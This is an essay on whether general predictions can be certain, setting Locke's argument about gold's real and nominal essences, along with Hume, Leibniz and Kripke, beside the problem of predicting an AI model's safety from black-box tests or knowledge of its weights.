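# Predicting from Observed Behaviour and Predicting from Inner Constitution

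## What is the question, and what would count as certainty?

A general prediction is a claim about all members of a kind, or about all of a system's responses, including those nobody has observed yet. "All gold survives the furnace" and "this AI model never helps anyone build a weapon" are both general predictions. People mostly base such claims on what they have seen the thing do. Sometimes they also know how it works inside, which seems to make the prediction more reliable. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much more reliable it becomes, and about whether any amount of observation could make such a prediction certain. Engineers who test machines they cannot open and people who decide whether an AI model is safe to release face the same problem.

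Suppose a smith has melted hundreds of pieces of a yellow metal, and none has lost any weight. Suppose also that testers have sent a company's AI model thousands of dangerous requests, and it has refused them all. The smith would like to say that the metal never loses weight when melted, and the company would like to say that the model always refuses dangerous requests. What would justify either claim?

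The gold example comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who denied that anyone could be certain that all gold withstands fire. Comparing an AI model to gold is only an analogy. The cases differ in at least one way, because the smith's claim covers many pieces of metal, while the company's covers many responses from one system.

A thing's observable profile is everything an observer can learn about it from outside, including its colour, its weight and how it responds when somebody heats it or, in the model's case, types a question. Its inner constitution is the internal structure that produces this profile. Gold's inner constitution is its atoms and how they hold together, and the model's is a very large collection of numbers. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume made nearly the same distinction using a loaf of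 bread. We learn the bread's colour, weight and consistency through our senses, but neither the senses nor reason can tell us which qualities enable it to nourish a body. Hume called these qualities its "secret powers". He also observed that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same, even though nothing looks more alike, so things that look alike may still differ in other ways.

### Three grounds for a general claim

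A prediction is certain if it follows necessarily from what somebody knows. This is a stricter standard than feeling sure. Hume granted that we "foresee, with certainty" that the next loaf will feed us, and then asked what reasoning could support that feeling.

Some general claims are true by definition, so nobody has to observe anything to know them. *The Problem of Induction*, Leah Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "All bachelors are unmarried" as a classic example of such an analytic proposition and contrasts it with "My bike tyre is flat", which somebody has to check by looking at the tyre. Hume put arithmetic and geometry in the same category as the claim about bachelors, since three times five equals half of thirty whatever the universe contains. Certainty of this kind is complete, but it can be uninformative. If a company defines a "safe model" as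 one that passes its tests, then every safe model certainly passes them, but nobody has learned anything about what the model will do next week.

Other general claims follow from premises that somebody already knows. If a machine takes any whole number, doubles it and prints the result, anyone who knows this can say that every number it prints will be even, including its answers to inputs nobody has typed. That conclusion is certain given the premise, but the premise has to be true. If a worn circuit occasionally makes the machine add one, the reasoning is still valid but the prediction fails. A premise about a physical machine is what Hume called a matter of fact, meaning that we can always conceive of its opposite without contradiction.

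That leaves past cases, which are all the smith and the company have so far. If every loaf of this sort has nourished people, it is sensible to infer that all bread of this sort nourishes. But the inference does not give certainty, since we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will look the same and poison somebody. Past cases can support a probable conclusion. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell distinguished logical principles that let us prove something certainly true from those that let us prove only a greater or less probability. He gave induction as perhaps the most important example of the second kind. Even the probability needs defending, since Hume thought that any argument from experience for trusting experience is circular. Henderson points out, though, that Hume's argument against a demonstration that the bread will nourish leaves open a demonstration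 that it is highly likely to.

Auditors of AI companies already work with degrees of confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they could rule out any material deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues add that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. The smith does not have this difficulty. A claim about what something "always" does needs a fixed subject, and "the company's model" may not refer to the same system for long.

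### The next case and every case

Predicting one instance takes much less evidence than predicting all of them. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for predicting the next trial. It assumes that the trials are independent and alike, and that before the first trial every possible success rate is equally likely. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a model that has passed all 1,000 of its tests, this is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

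On the same assumptions, the probability that the next *m* trials all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 passes, the model has roughly an even chance of passing all of the next 1,000 trials, and about one chance in a thousand of passing all of the next million. The probability approaches zero as *m* grows, so a record that makes success on the next trial nearly certain can still leave it very improbable that the model will always succeed.

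Suppose someone else starts with even odds on "it never fails" and spreads the other half of their belief evenly over all the success rates. After the same 1,000 passes, that person should think the general claim itself 99.9% probable. The two people have seen the same evidence and disagree only because they started with different assumptions. A good reason to think that the thing's structure rules out failure would justify starting nearer the second person's position, so this is one place where knowledge of the inner constitution might help. Neither person ever reaches certainty, and both assume that future trials will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a model moves from a test laboratory to millions of users.

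### What there is to know about an AI model

Most of today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of small processing units, called neurons, with each layer passing its results to the next. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection between neurons. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes.

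An activation is the number that a neuron produces while the network is handling a particular input. If a neuron receives 3 and 2 over connections with weights 2 and −1, it computes 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4, and its activation is 4. If it receives 1 and 5 instead, the sum is −3, which a common type of neuron turns into 0. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. (Neurons in actual networks usually add a learned constant as well.) A large language model has billions of weights and produces a new set of activations for every input. Its inner constitution is the weights together with the plan by which the layers connect, and the activations are what this constitution produces for a particular input.

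In a behavioural, or black-box, evaluation, testers judge a model only by its outputs. They run it on a set of questions or requests and compare the outputs with reference answers or with a standard for what counts as harmful. The method is quick, takes few resources, and suits checking many behaviours at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, formalises this by treating a model as a function *f* from a set *X* of possible inputs to a set *Y* of outputs. Behavioural study examines the pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set *D*, a subset of *X*.

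The company's "always" is a claim about all of *X*, but its evidence comes only from *D*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts ten pieces long, so *D* will be a tiny fraction of *X* however much the testers do. Testers normally assume that behaviour on *D* is a good guide to behaviour on the rest of *X*, but *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) disputes this on mathematical grounds.

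White-box access is access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with this access can work with the model's activations and with its gradients, which measure how much a result would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly. They can also train the model further. A developer can provide all of this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

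Researchers can have all of a model's numbers without knowing what they do. Interpretability research tries to explain what the internal parts of a model represent and compute. Barez and colleagues illustrate the standard of proof with an imaginary neuron for the colour blue. If its activation is high whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, that shows a correlation. If researchers also raise or lower the activation themselves, and the model's output moves towards or away from blue things, they have evidence that the neuron plays a causal part. Real neurons are seldom this simple. Many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, which is one reason the work is slow.

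The last distinction is between a capability and a performance. A performance is what a model did on some occasion, while a capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. A model that gets a sum wrong when it must answer at once may get it right when it can write out the intermediate steps, but it would be odd to say that it gained a capability in between.

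Jo and Wilson (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a test score is therefore an inference to a capability, even when people present it as a measurement. The simplest theory behind such inferences, which they find in nearly all current evaluations, comes from the testing of humans. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

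φ = θ + ε

If the errors are random, they cancel out over many questions and the average approaches θ. Jo and Wilson doubt that this holds for AI models, because the models' scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding conversation. A more realistic equation therefore needs a further term for each. Averaging over more questions in the same format does not remove a shift that the format causes. The result also depends on the choice of theory. Item response theory, another standard approach, takes account of how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates.

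### Two simple answers

One answer to the smith and the company is that observable behaviour is enough. People care about what the metal does in the fire and what the model does when somebody asks it for something dangerous. If the tests are many and varied, there seems to be nothing more to know.

This is partly right, since someone who had the whole profile, every response to every input, would have no unobserved cases left to predict. But nobody has it for a large model. Barez and colleagues note that two models with the same input–output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one from robust features of the problem and the other from brittle shortcuts. This matters for prediction only if the models differ on some untested input, which is the normal situation with a finite test set. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release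 do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. A model that did not do something in a test may also still be able to do it. Finite testing can nevertheless settle some questions. Two tests settle how a lamp responds to its switch if we know that the switch has two positions and that the lamp depends on nothing else, but we would still need to explain how we know those two things.

The rival answer is that a general prediction requires knowledge of the inner constitution, and that this knowledge would make the prediction certain. The constitution produces both the observed and the unobserved responses, so it seems reasonable to look there for a guarantee. This answer is plainly too strong as a claim about all prediction, since people relied on bread for thousands of years without any chemistry. It is more plausible as a claim about certainty, but it still faces a practical objection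 and a philosophical one.

The practical objection is that someone can have full access to a thing's constitution without understanding it. The company has all of its model's weights, but according to Barez and colleagues, explanations of what such weights do take substantial resources to produce and are often incomplete, because researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. The philosophical objection comes from Hume, who argued that nobody can work out what a thing will do by examining its parts and reasoning alone. Where an effect depends on "intricate machinery or secret structure of parts", we learn of the connection by experience, just as we learn what to expect from a loaf that looks a certain way. If he was right, a smith who could see the metal's atoms would still need past cases to know how such atoms behave in a fire.

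## Why did Locke say we cannot be certain that all gold is fixed?

Some sixty years before Hume wrote about bread, Locke considered the general prediction that all gold is fixed, meaning that fire does not drive it off as vapour. Every goldsmith relied on this prediction. Gold can stay in a goldsmith's furnace for days and weigh the same afterwards, whereas mercury boils away over a moderate flame. Locke had no particular suspicion about gold, but he denied that people knew the claim to be true, however many believed it.

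Locke makes the argument in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published in December 1689. The *Essay* is cited by book, chapter and section, so IV.vi.8 means Book IV, chapter vi, section 8. Locke's opponents included the Scholastics, university philosophers who followed Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, they held that a piece of gold has a "substantial form", an immaterial thing that makes it gold and causes its colour, weight and other characteristic qualities. Locke found such forms unintelligible. He was more sympathetic to the corpuscular theory, which his mentor, the chemist Robert Boyle, defended. On that theory, bodies consist of particles that are too small to see and move one another by impact. The particles' size, shape and motion explain the body's colour and other observable qualities.

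Scholars dispute whether Locke believed the corpuscular theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Philosophy of Science* cites passages where he writes as if it were true and others where he doubts that it could ever explain what it is meant to explain. In IV.iii.16 he says that it is not his business to decide which hypothesis is truest. His argument about gold does not require the theory, only the assumption that gold's observable qualities depend on something inside it that nobody has discovered.

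### Ideas, qualities and essences

Locke uses "idea" for whatever a mind has before it when it perceives or thinks, such as the yellow we see or the notion of a triangle. Simple ideas, like that one shade of yellow, can combine into complex ones. A quality is a power in a thing to produce an idea in us. Primary qualities are those a body keeps however finely we divide it, namely solidity, extension (taking up space), shape, number, and motion or rest. Secondary qualities include colours, sounds, smells and tastes. The arrangement of gold's particles makes us see yellow, but on Locke's account nothing in them resembles the yellow we see. Bodies also have powers to change one another, as the sun can melt wax. Fixedness seems to belong with these powers, since it concerns what fire can and cannot do to the metal.

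In *Of the Names of Substances*, chapter vi of Book III, Locke defines the two essences he uses in his argument. The nominal essence of gold is the complex idea that the word "gold" stands for. His example, in III.vi.2, is a body that is yellow, of a certain weight, malleable, fusible (it melts) and fixed. The real essence is the constitution of the body's "insensible parts", on which those qualities and all its other properties depend. He compares the difference to two people's ideas of the clock at Strasbourg. One knows all the springs and wheels inside it, while the other, a visitor from the country, sees the hand move and hears the clock strike.

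The nominal essence of gold includes only those of its observable qualities that speakers use to define the word. Speakers can choose different qualities, and Locke himself varies his choice. By IV.vi.8 he has left out fixedness and describes gold as yellow, malleable, fusible and heavier than any other known body. Platinum later turned out to be denser than gold, so anyone who kept strictly to that definition would now have to say that there is no gold. This need not have troubled Locke, because people can revise a definition. He held that nature makes things alike in various respects, but that people decide which similar things to give a common name.

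A triangle's two essences are the same. In III.iii.18 Locke says that three lines enclosing a space are both what the word "triangle" means and the source of all a triangle's other properties. A geometer can therefore prove from the definition, without measuring any triangles, that the angles add up to two right angles. The two essences differ in the gold ring on Locke's finger. We call it "gold" because of its colour, weight, fusibility and fixedness, but an unseen constitution produces those properties.

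### The dilemma

Locke sets out the argument in *Of Universal Propositions*, chapter vi of Book IV. He counts people as certain of a general proposition only if they perceive for themselves that the ideas in it agree or disagree. To be certain that all gold is fixed, someone would have to know which things the word "gold" covers, and would also have to perceive that anything it covers must be fixed. Sections 4 to 10 then come to this:

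1. "Gold" stands either for whatever has a certain real essence or for whatever fits a certain nominal essence.
2. If it stands for whatever has a certain real essence, nobody can be sure which pieces of matter are gold, because nobody knows what that essence is.
3. If it stands for whatever fits a nominal essence that leaves fixedness out, we can tell which pieces are gold, but we perceive no necessary connexion between the qualities on the list and fixedness.
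4. If it stands for whatever fits a nominal essence that includes fixedness, "all gold is fixed" is certain, but it tells us only what the word means.
5. So nobody can be certain that all gold is fixed, if that is to be a claim about how the metal behaves.

Locke thought his scholastic opponents used "gold" to name an unknown real essence. In IV.vi.5 he compares them to a blind man trying to say which flowers have the colour of a pansy, with no idea of that colour. He adds that even if we could pick out every lump that has the real essence of gold, we would still not know what that essence was, so we could not perceive that it makes a lump withstand fire.

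Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, objected to this part of the *Essay* in a book-length reply he wrote in 1704. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on real essence quotes his answer that a thing's outer features can stand in for an essence we do not know. When Leibniz thinks of a body that is yellow, melts, and survives cupellation (a refiner's test), he takes himself to be thinking of a body with a hidden essence that produces those features. He seems to be right about how people talk. Most of us use "gold" to mean something like "whatever this ring is made of", and we would stop calling a lump gold if it turned out to be different inside.

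We can talk about a hidden essence without being certain which lumps have it. To be certain, we would need the outer features to guarantee the essence, and Locke had evidence that they do not. He reports in III.vi.8 that chemists often look in vain in one sample of sulphur, antimony or vitriol for qualities they have found in another sample with the same name. If all the samples shared a real essence, this would be as impossible as finding two circles with different properties. Locke did think that things which agree in many observable qualities probably agree in their inner constitution too, but that is not certainty. Leibniz could hardly object, since he says in *New Essays* that no number of experiences can assure us of a universal truth forever unless reason shows us that it is necessary.

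The more interesting case is where "gold" means a body with certain listed qualities, because Locke thinks we ought to use the word this way. We can then say which bodies are gold, but their yellow colour, great weight, malleability and fusibility, alone or together, do not show us that they must also be fixed. Locke leaves open whether there is a necessary connexion. In IV.vi.9, speaking of malleability, he says that any connexion it has with gold's other qualities depends on "the real constitution of its insensible parts". The Strasbourg clock illustrates the point, although Locke does not use it for this. The visitor sees the hand reach twelve and then hears the bell. The two go together reliably because the same wheels drive both, but no one could tell from how the hand looks that a bell would follow.

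### Why a better definition does not help

We can be certain that all gold is fixed if we define "gold" as a yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible and fixed body. Locke agrees, but says in IV.vi.9 that this is the kind of certainty we have when we say that a centaur is four-footed. We can be certain of that even though there are no centaurs, so this kind of certainty gives us no knowledge of how any existing thing behaves.

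Locke calls a statement trifling when it only repeats part of what a word means. In *Of Trifling Propositions*, chapter viii of Book IV, he imagines a man who takes a bag of counters and calls one a pound, another a shilling and another a penny. The man can correctly add them up to a great sum "without being one jot the richer". Similarly, if fusibility is part of the meaning of "gold", telling people who already know that meaning that all gold is fusible is just playing with sounds. But they would learn something if told that whatever has sense, motion, reason and laughter will fall asleep if it takes opium, because the effect of opium is not part of what "man" means.

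A claim can be both certain and instructive. Locke's example in IV.viii.8 is that the exterior angle of a triangle is bigger than either of the opposite interior angles. This follows from the definition of a triangle, but it teaches us something because the definition does not mention exterior angles. But according to IV.viii.9, general claims about substances such as gold are mostly trifling if they are certain, and uncertain if they are instructive.

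The longer definition also doesn't help a smith in practice. Under the shorter one, the smith could recognise gold by its colour, weight and softness, but was unsure whether every piece would survive the fire. Under the longer one, it is certain that every piece of gold survives the fire, but the smith cannot be sure that a yellow lump is gold until it has been in the furnace. The smith is now uncertain about which lumps to call gold, and still doesn't know whether all heavy, yellow, malleable, fusible lumps are fixed.

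Adding more observed qualities to the definition of gold repeats the problem. Locke points out that once the definition includes fixedness, we are just as unsure whether gold must dissolve in aqua regia, a mixture of acids that attacks gold although most single acids do not. If we test that and add it to the definition, some further quality will be in doubt. In IV.vi.10 he allows that each addition makes the word more precise, but it doesn't help us draw certain conclusions about qualities outside the definition, because we have learned more of gold's effects without learning what causes them.

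This is convincing about certainty, but longer lists of properties are still useful. A lump that matches gold in ten respects is less likely to be something else than one that matches it in two. Locke allows for this in IV.xii.9, where he says that a longer list is no help to certain knowledge of gold's remaining properties, but adds in brackets that "perhaps it may be to conjecture".

### The exceptions

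Locke allows that we can be certain of some general truths about substances, though very few. Some of these concern qualities that exclude one another. In IV.iii.15 (*Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*), he says that a thing can have only one colour, one smell or one shape at a time. If yellow is part of what "gold" means, we can therefore be certain that no gold is blue. An opal seems to show two colours at once, but Locke replies that differently placed eyes receive light from different parts of the stone, so no single part is both yellow and azure. The principle looks stronger for colours than for smells, since a glass of wine can smell of both cherries and smoke. Locke would presumably answer that different particles in the wine produce the two smells.

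The other exceptions are a few positive connexions among primary qualities. Having a shape requires taking up space, and a body that passes on motion by bumping into another must be solid (IV.iii.14). We can therefore be certain that a piece of gold with a shape takes up space, and that a gold ball which knocks another ball across a table is solid. We can make these predictions about every piece of gold that will ever exist without needing to test them.

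The certain predictions on this list all either rule out a rival quality of the same sort or state what it takes to be a body. None of them lets a smith infer gold's weight from its colour, or what fire will do to it from its weight. Still, these exceptions show that Locke has no general principle that claims about substances must be uncertain. He writes in IV.vi.10 that if anyone discovered a necessary connexion between gold's malleability and its colour or weight, "all gold is malleable" would be as certain as the theorem about the angles of a triangle. He concludes that nobody has perceived such a connexion, and that closer study of the observable qualities will not reveal one. He also doubted whether even a view of the particles would reveal it.

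### Certainty or reasonable belief?

Locke applies the same reasoning to poison as to gold. In IV.vi.15 he takes "man" to mean a body of the ordinary human shape with sense, voluntary motion and reason. We cannot work out from that description what hemlock will do to such a body, and Locke observes that some animals eat hemlock safely. So we cannot be certain that hemlock will poison all men, that all men sleep from time to time, or that no man could live on wood or stones. We must make trials on particular people and animals, and be content with probability about the rest.

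Locke's argument still leaves us good reason to avoid hemlock. He grants in IV.vi.13 that observant people can "often guess right at what experience has not yet discovered to them", and adds in IV.xii.10 that someone practised in careful experiments will guess better than someone who is not. He only refuses to call these guesses knowledge. In IV.iii.14 he says that when four of gold's qualities are present, the fifth may be as probable as you like, but "the highest probability amounts not to certainty", and without certainty there is no true knowledge.

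That is a very demanding use of "knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Locke's philosophy of science traces it to Aristotle's ideal of *scientia*, certain knowledge of necessary truths demonstrable from self-evident premises. Locke thought the Scholastics were mistaken to expect such knowledge in the study of nature, but he kept their standard for what counts as knowledge. Most people today would say that the smith knows gold will survive the furnace. They may agree with Locke about gold and the evidence but use "know" less strictly.

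Locke divides arguments into demonstrative and probable ones. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume complains that this forces us to say it is only probable that all men must die or that the sun will rise tomorrow. He proposed a third class, "proofs", for arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt, and his terms are closer to ordinary speech. Adding this class does not turn the smith's evidence into a demonstration, and Hume did not think it did.

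The central step of Locke's argument holds even without his strict definition of knowledge and his talk of perceiving connexions between ideas. "This lump is yellow, malleable, fusible and very heavy" does not entail "this lump is fixed", because we can describe without contradiction a lump that has those four qualities and turns to vapour in the fire. Adding the premise that everything with the four qualities is fixed would make the inference valid, but that premise is the general prediction we were trying to establish. So a list of observed qualities does not make the prediction certain, whatever theory of the mind we prefer. Only the further claim that nothing less than certainty counts as knowledge depends on the strict definition.

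Locke still thinks that experience can justify strong belief. In IV.xvi.6 he discusses what everyone has always observed, such as that fire melts lead and that iron sinks in water and floats on mercury. Such probabilities "rise so near to certainty" that they govern our thoughts and actions as completely as a demonstration would. He calls the resulting belief "assurance", and ranks confidence, conjecture and doubt below it. Strictly, the passage concerns particular facts, such as a report that a fire melted some lead or a prediction that this will happen again. Locke reasons that constant observation points to "steady and regular causes", even where we do not know what they are. The smith can therefore have assurance about the next lump of gold. Locke does not say how much assurance anyone may have about every lump, which is a much larger claim, as Laplace's rule shows.

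Locke even allows people to hold probable beliefs about inner constitutions they cannot be certain of. In IV.xvi.12 he notes that rubbing two bodies hard together produces heat and sometimes fire, and infers by analogy that heat is a violent agitation of particles too small to perceive. He offers this as a reasonable guess, and physicists later found it broadly correct.

Although we are to act in the same way on assurance and certainty, one of Locke's own stories suggests that the difference between them is more than verbal. In IV.xv.5, in the chapter *Of Probability*, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that in cold weather the water in Holland becomes so hard that it would bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange tales, but now he is sure that the man is lying. Locke tells the story to show how hard it is for even a good witness to overcome uniform experience.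 It also shows how uniform experience can mislead, because all the water the king knew of had been liquid, but it had also all been warm.

Goldsmiths had likewise seen gold only in a limited range of heat. Gold boils at a little under 3,000 °C, far hotter than their furnaces, and above that temperature it vaporises like any other metal. They had good reason to expect the next lump to stay fixed in the next furnace, but "all gold is fixed" is false if no limit is placed on the heat of the fire.

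## Would knowing gold's inner constitution make the prediction certain?

The goldsmiths had only seen gold in furnaces too cool to boil it. They might hope to predict more reliably what would happen in a hotter furnace by learning what gold consists of, since whatever holds the metal together at lower temperatures should also determine what happens at higher ones. Locke considered this possibility several times in the *Essay* and seems to give two incompatible answers.

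### Locke's two answers

In *Of Universal Propositions*, Locke asks what would follow if we could "begin at the other end", with gold's particles instead of its colour and weight (IV.vi.10). If we discovered what its colour consists in, what makes it heavy, and which texture of parts makes it malleable, fusible and fixed, we could make general claims about gold with certainty. In IV.vi.11 he adds that someone who knew the constitution, and how gold's qualities flow from it, could work out its properties from the idea alone, without needing any gold, as a geometer can study triangles without having a triangular object.

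Locke had already given some examples in IV.iii.25. A watchmaker can predict that a scrap of paper laid on the balance will stop a watch until somebody removes it. If we knew the particles of hemlock, opium and a human body as well as the watchmaker knows the watch, we could say without trial that hemlock kills and opium brings sleep. We might also see why aqua regia dissolves gold but not silver, while aqua fortis (nitric acid) dissolves silver but not gold. Locke thinks this would perhaps be no harder than it is for a smith to see why one key opens a lock and another does not.

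Locke is much less optimistic in IV.vi.7, where he says that even if we knew the constitutions of bodies, we would have "only experimental (not universal) knowledge", certain only for the instance in front of us. He thinks so because we cannot conceive of any connection between the size, shape and motion of particles and a sensation such as yellow. If somebody showed us the exact arrangement of particles in a yellow lump, we would learn that this arrangement goes with yellow here, but not why it must do so everywhere.

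The passages conflict less than they seem to, because they discuss different effects. The examples of watches and locks concern bodies acting on other bodies, whereas IV.vi.7 concerns bodies producing sensations. Fixedness is an effect of the first kind, since it depends on whether heat drives the metal's parts apart. So IV.vi.7 does not obviously prevent us from deducing fixedness.

But Locke found some of the ways bodies act on each other just as hard to understand. Jones points out in *Locke on Real Essences, Intelligibility, and Natural Kinds* (2010) that Locke admitted he could not explain how the parts of a body cohere, how motion passes from one body to another on impact, or how gravity works. In IV.iii.29 Locke attributes cohesion and the rules of motion to the will of God. A metal withstands fire if its parts still cohere when hot, so fixedness depends on cohesion, which Locke could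 not explain.

Jones also offers a way to reconcile the passages by treating a real essence as a structure together with its necessary connexion to the observable qualities. On this reading, IV.vi.7 describes what we would know if we knew only the structure, and IV.vi.11 describes what we would know if we also knew the connexion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P. Kyle Stanford similarly includes a body's causal powers in its real essence, so that anyone who knew the essence could deduce all the observable properties.

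This fits Locke's wording in IV.vi.10, where he says we are ignorant both of gold's constitution and of how its qualities flow from it. But it also makes the hopeful answer less surprising, because if the connexion with fixedness is part of gold's real essence, anyone who knows the essence can deduce that gold is fixed. We still need to ask how anyone could know the connexion.

### What the deduction needs

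A body's behaviour also depends on what is around it, as Locke argues in IV.vi.11. He says that a piece of gold cut off from the influence of all other bodies would immediately lose its colour and weight, and perhaps its malleability. Water on its own would stop being fluid. Most animals soon die without air, and we cannot find the source of an elephant's powers by looking only inside the elephant.

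Locke was right about most of this. Gold has no light to reflect in the dark, its weight is the pull of the Earth, and liquid water in empty space boils and freezes. He was probably wrong about malleability. It comes from the bonds between the gold atoms, so a lone lump of gold would keep it.

These passages together suggest an argument for the smith's prediction:

1. All gold has constitution *C*.
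2. By the laws of nature, anything with constitution *C* in surroundings *S* stays fixed.
3. This furnace provides surroundings *S*.
4. So all gold stays fixed in this furnace.

Locke never writes this argument out, but he asks for each of the three things its premises supply: the constitution, the laws linking it to the quality, and the surroundings. The conclusion is certain given all the premises, but it doesn't follow if we drop any of them.

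He thought people would never be able to use such an argument. According to IV.vi.14, we would have to know what changes the particles of one body regularly produce in those of another, how they produce them, and which particles cause which sensations. He thought we could learn this only by revelation, and that even revelation would not be enough unless our senses were sharp enough to perceive the particles in the body in front of us. Without such senses, we could not tell whether that body had constitution *C*, so we could not apply a law about everything that has it.

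### Where could the laws come from?

Leibniz was more optimistic about reason than Locke in his *New Essays*, published posthumously in 1765. Locke held that God had arbitrarily attached the sensation of yellow to certain motions of particles. Leibniz replied in II.viii.13 that God does not act so arbitrarily, and that a sensation must correspond to its cause in some orderly way, as an ellipse corresponds to the circle it is projected from. The two shapes differ, but someone who knows how the circle is tilted can work out the ellipse. If colours correspond to motions in this way, then yellow follows from gold's constitution, even if we perceive the relation too confusedly to work it out.

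Leibniz also thought that general principles could tell us about bodies outside us, which Locke had denied. His example is the principle that nature acts by the shortest way, or at least the most determinate one. He says this principle explains almost all of optics.

A flat mirror shows how such an explanation works. Suppose light travels from a lamp to the mirror and then to an eye. Imagine a second eye behind the mirror, where the first eye's reflection appears to be. Every point on the mirror is equally far from the two eyes, so a path from the lamp through that point is the same length whichever eye it ends at. The shortest path to the imaginary eye is a straight line, which makes the same angle with the mirror on both sides. So light that takes the shortest path must leave the mirror at the angle at which it arrived, and we can deduce this without measuring any beams.

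The deduction still needs the premise that light takes the shortest path, which is not a truth of logic. Light reflecting off some curved mirrors takes a longer path than the neighbouring paths, so the simple version of the principle is false. By Leibniz's own account, we have to learn the laws governing gold in a furnace from experience unless reason can show that they are necessary.

Hume denied that reason could show this about any causal law. In the *Enquiry* he imagines one billiard ball rolling towards another. Someone who had never seen a collision could suppose, without contradiction, that the first ball will stop dead, bounce straight back or leap off to one side. He adds that geometry helps us apply a law of motion, for example when we design a machine, but could never have led us to discover the law. His list of the most basic principles we are likely to find in nature includes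 gravity, the cohesion of parts and the communication of motion by impact, all of which had puzzled Locke.

This objection applies even to the watchmaker. His only basis for knowing that the paper will stop the balance is that solid things have always got in one another's way. Jones reads Locke's example similarly, as a judgement that relies on our familiarity with how bodies push one another.

Knowing gold's constitution is still useful if Hume is right. The four-step argument can fail only if at least one of its three premises is false. If each premise has a one in a thousand chance of being false, the conclusion is only probable, but the chance that it is wrong is at most three in a thousand. Evidence for the laws can also come from iron, mercury and everything else that people have tested, since the same laws govern them all.

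### Does all gold have the same constitution?

The premise that all gold has constitution *C* depends partly on what "gold" means. In the 1970s, much as Leibniz had before them, the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can name a hidden constitution before anyone has discovered it.

In *Naming and Necessity*, which began as lectures in 1970, Kripke supposes that an optical illusion has fooled everyone and that gold is really blue. We would then say that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Iron pyrites, or "fool's gold", looks like gold but is a different substance. Kripke concludes that "gold" names the stuff in our samples, whatever that turns out to be. Chemists found that it is the element with atomic number 79, whose atoms each have 79 protons. Putnam adds, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), that the ancient Greeks might have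 had a metal that none of their tests could tell apart from gold. On his view it would not have been gold even then, because its hidden structure was different.

If Kripke and Putnam are right, nothing could be gold without having atomic number 79. We needed experiments to discover this, but Kripke argues that a truth can be necessary even if we can learn it only from experience. "All gold has 79 protons in each atom" still does not entail "all gold is fixed" (not lost when heated in a furnace) without further premises about the laws of nature and the gold's surroundings.

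Their view does weaken Locke's complaint that nobody can tell which lumps have the real essence, because laboratories can now measure atomic number. One common instrument fires X-rays at a sample and identifies the elements from the X-rays that come back. It reads only a thin surface layer, though, so it can miss the tungsten that forgers have hidden inside gold bars. Weighing the bar does not expose the fraud either, because tungsten has a density of 19.25 grams per cubic centimetre and gold 19.28.

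Scholars disagree about whether Locke himself thought that things alike in appearance share a real essence. Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, pressed him on this in the 1690s. If there were several suns, Stillingfleet asked, wouldn't each have the real essence of the sun? Locke replied, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a "true sun" is anything with the combination of observable qualities that we call "sun". He avoided saying whether the suns would be alike inside.

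Matthew Stuart and Pauline Phemister think Locke's philosophy leaves room for natural kinds, meaning groups that exist whether or not anyone classifies them. They can point to his view that outwardly similar things are probably similar inside (III.vi.36). But he also says that many things with the same name differ from one another inside as much as things with different names do (III.x.20).

Jones argues against Stuart and Phemister by separating two claims. The "top-down" thesis is that things with similar observable qualities have similar structures, and the "bottom-up" thesis is that things with similar structures have similar observable qualities. A goldsmith would need the first to infer that a new yellow lump has the same structure as the old ones, and the second to infer that it will behave as they did. Jones thinks Locke could justify neither, since Locke found the link between structure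 and quality inconceivable. This is a good reason to deny that Locke could be certain of either thesis, but a weaker reason to deny that he found them probable, because he was willing to guess by analogy about particles he could not see.

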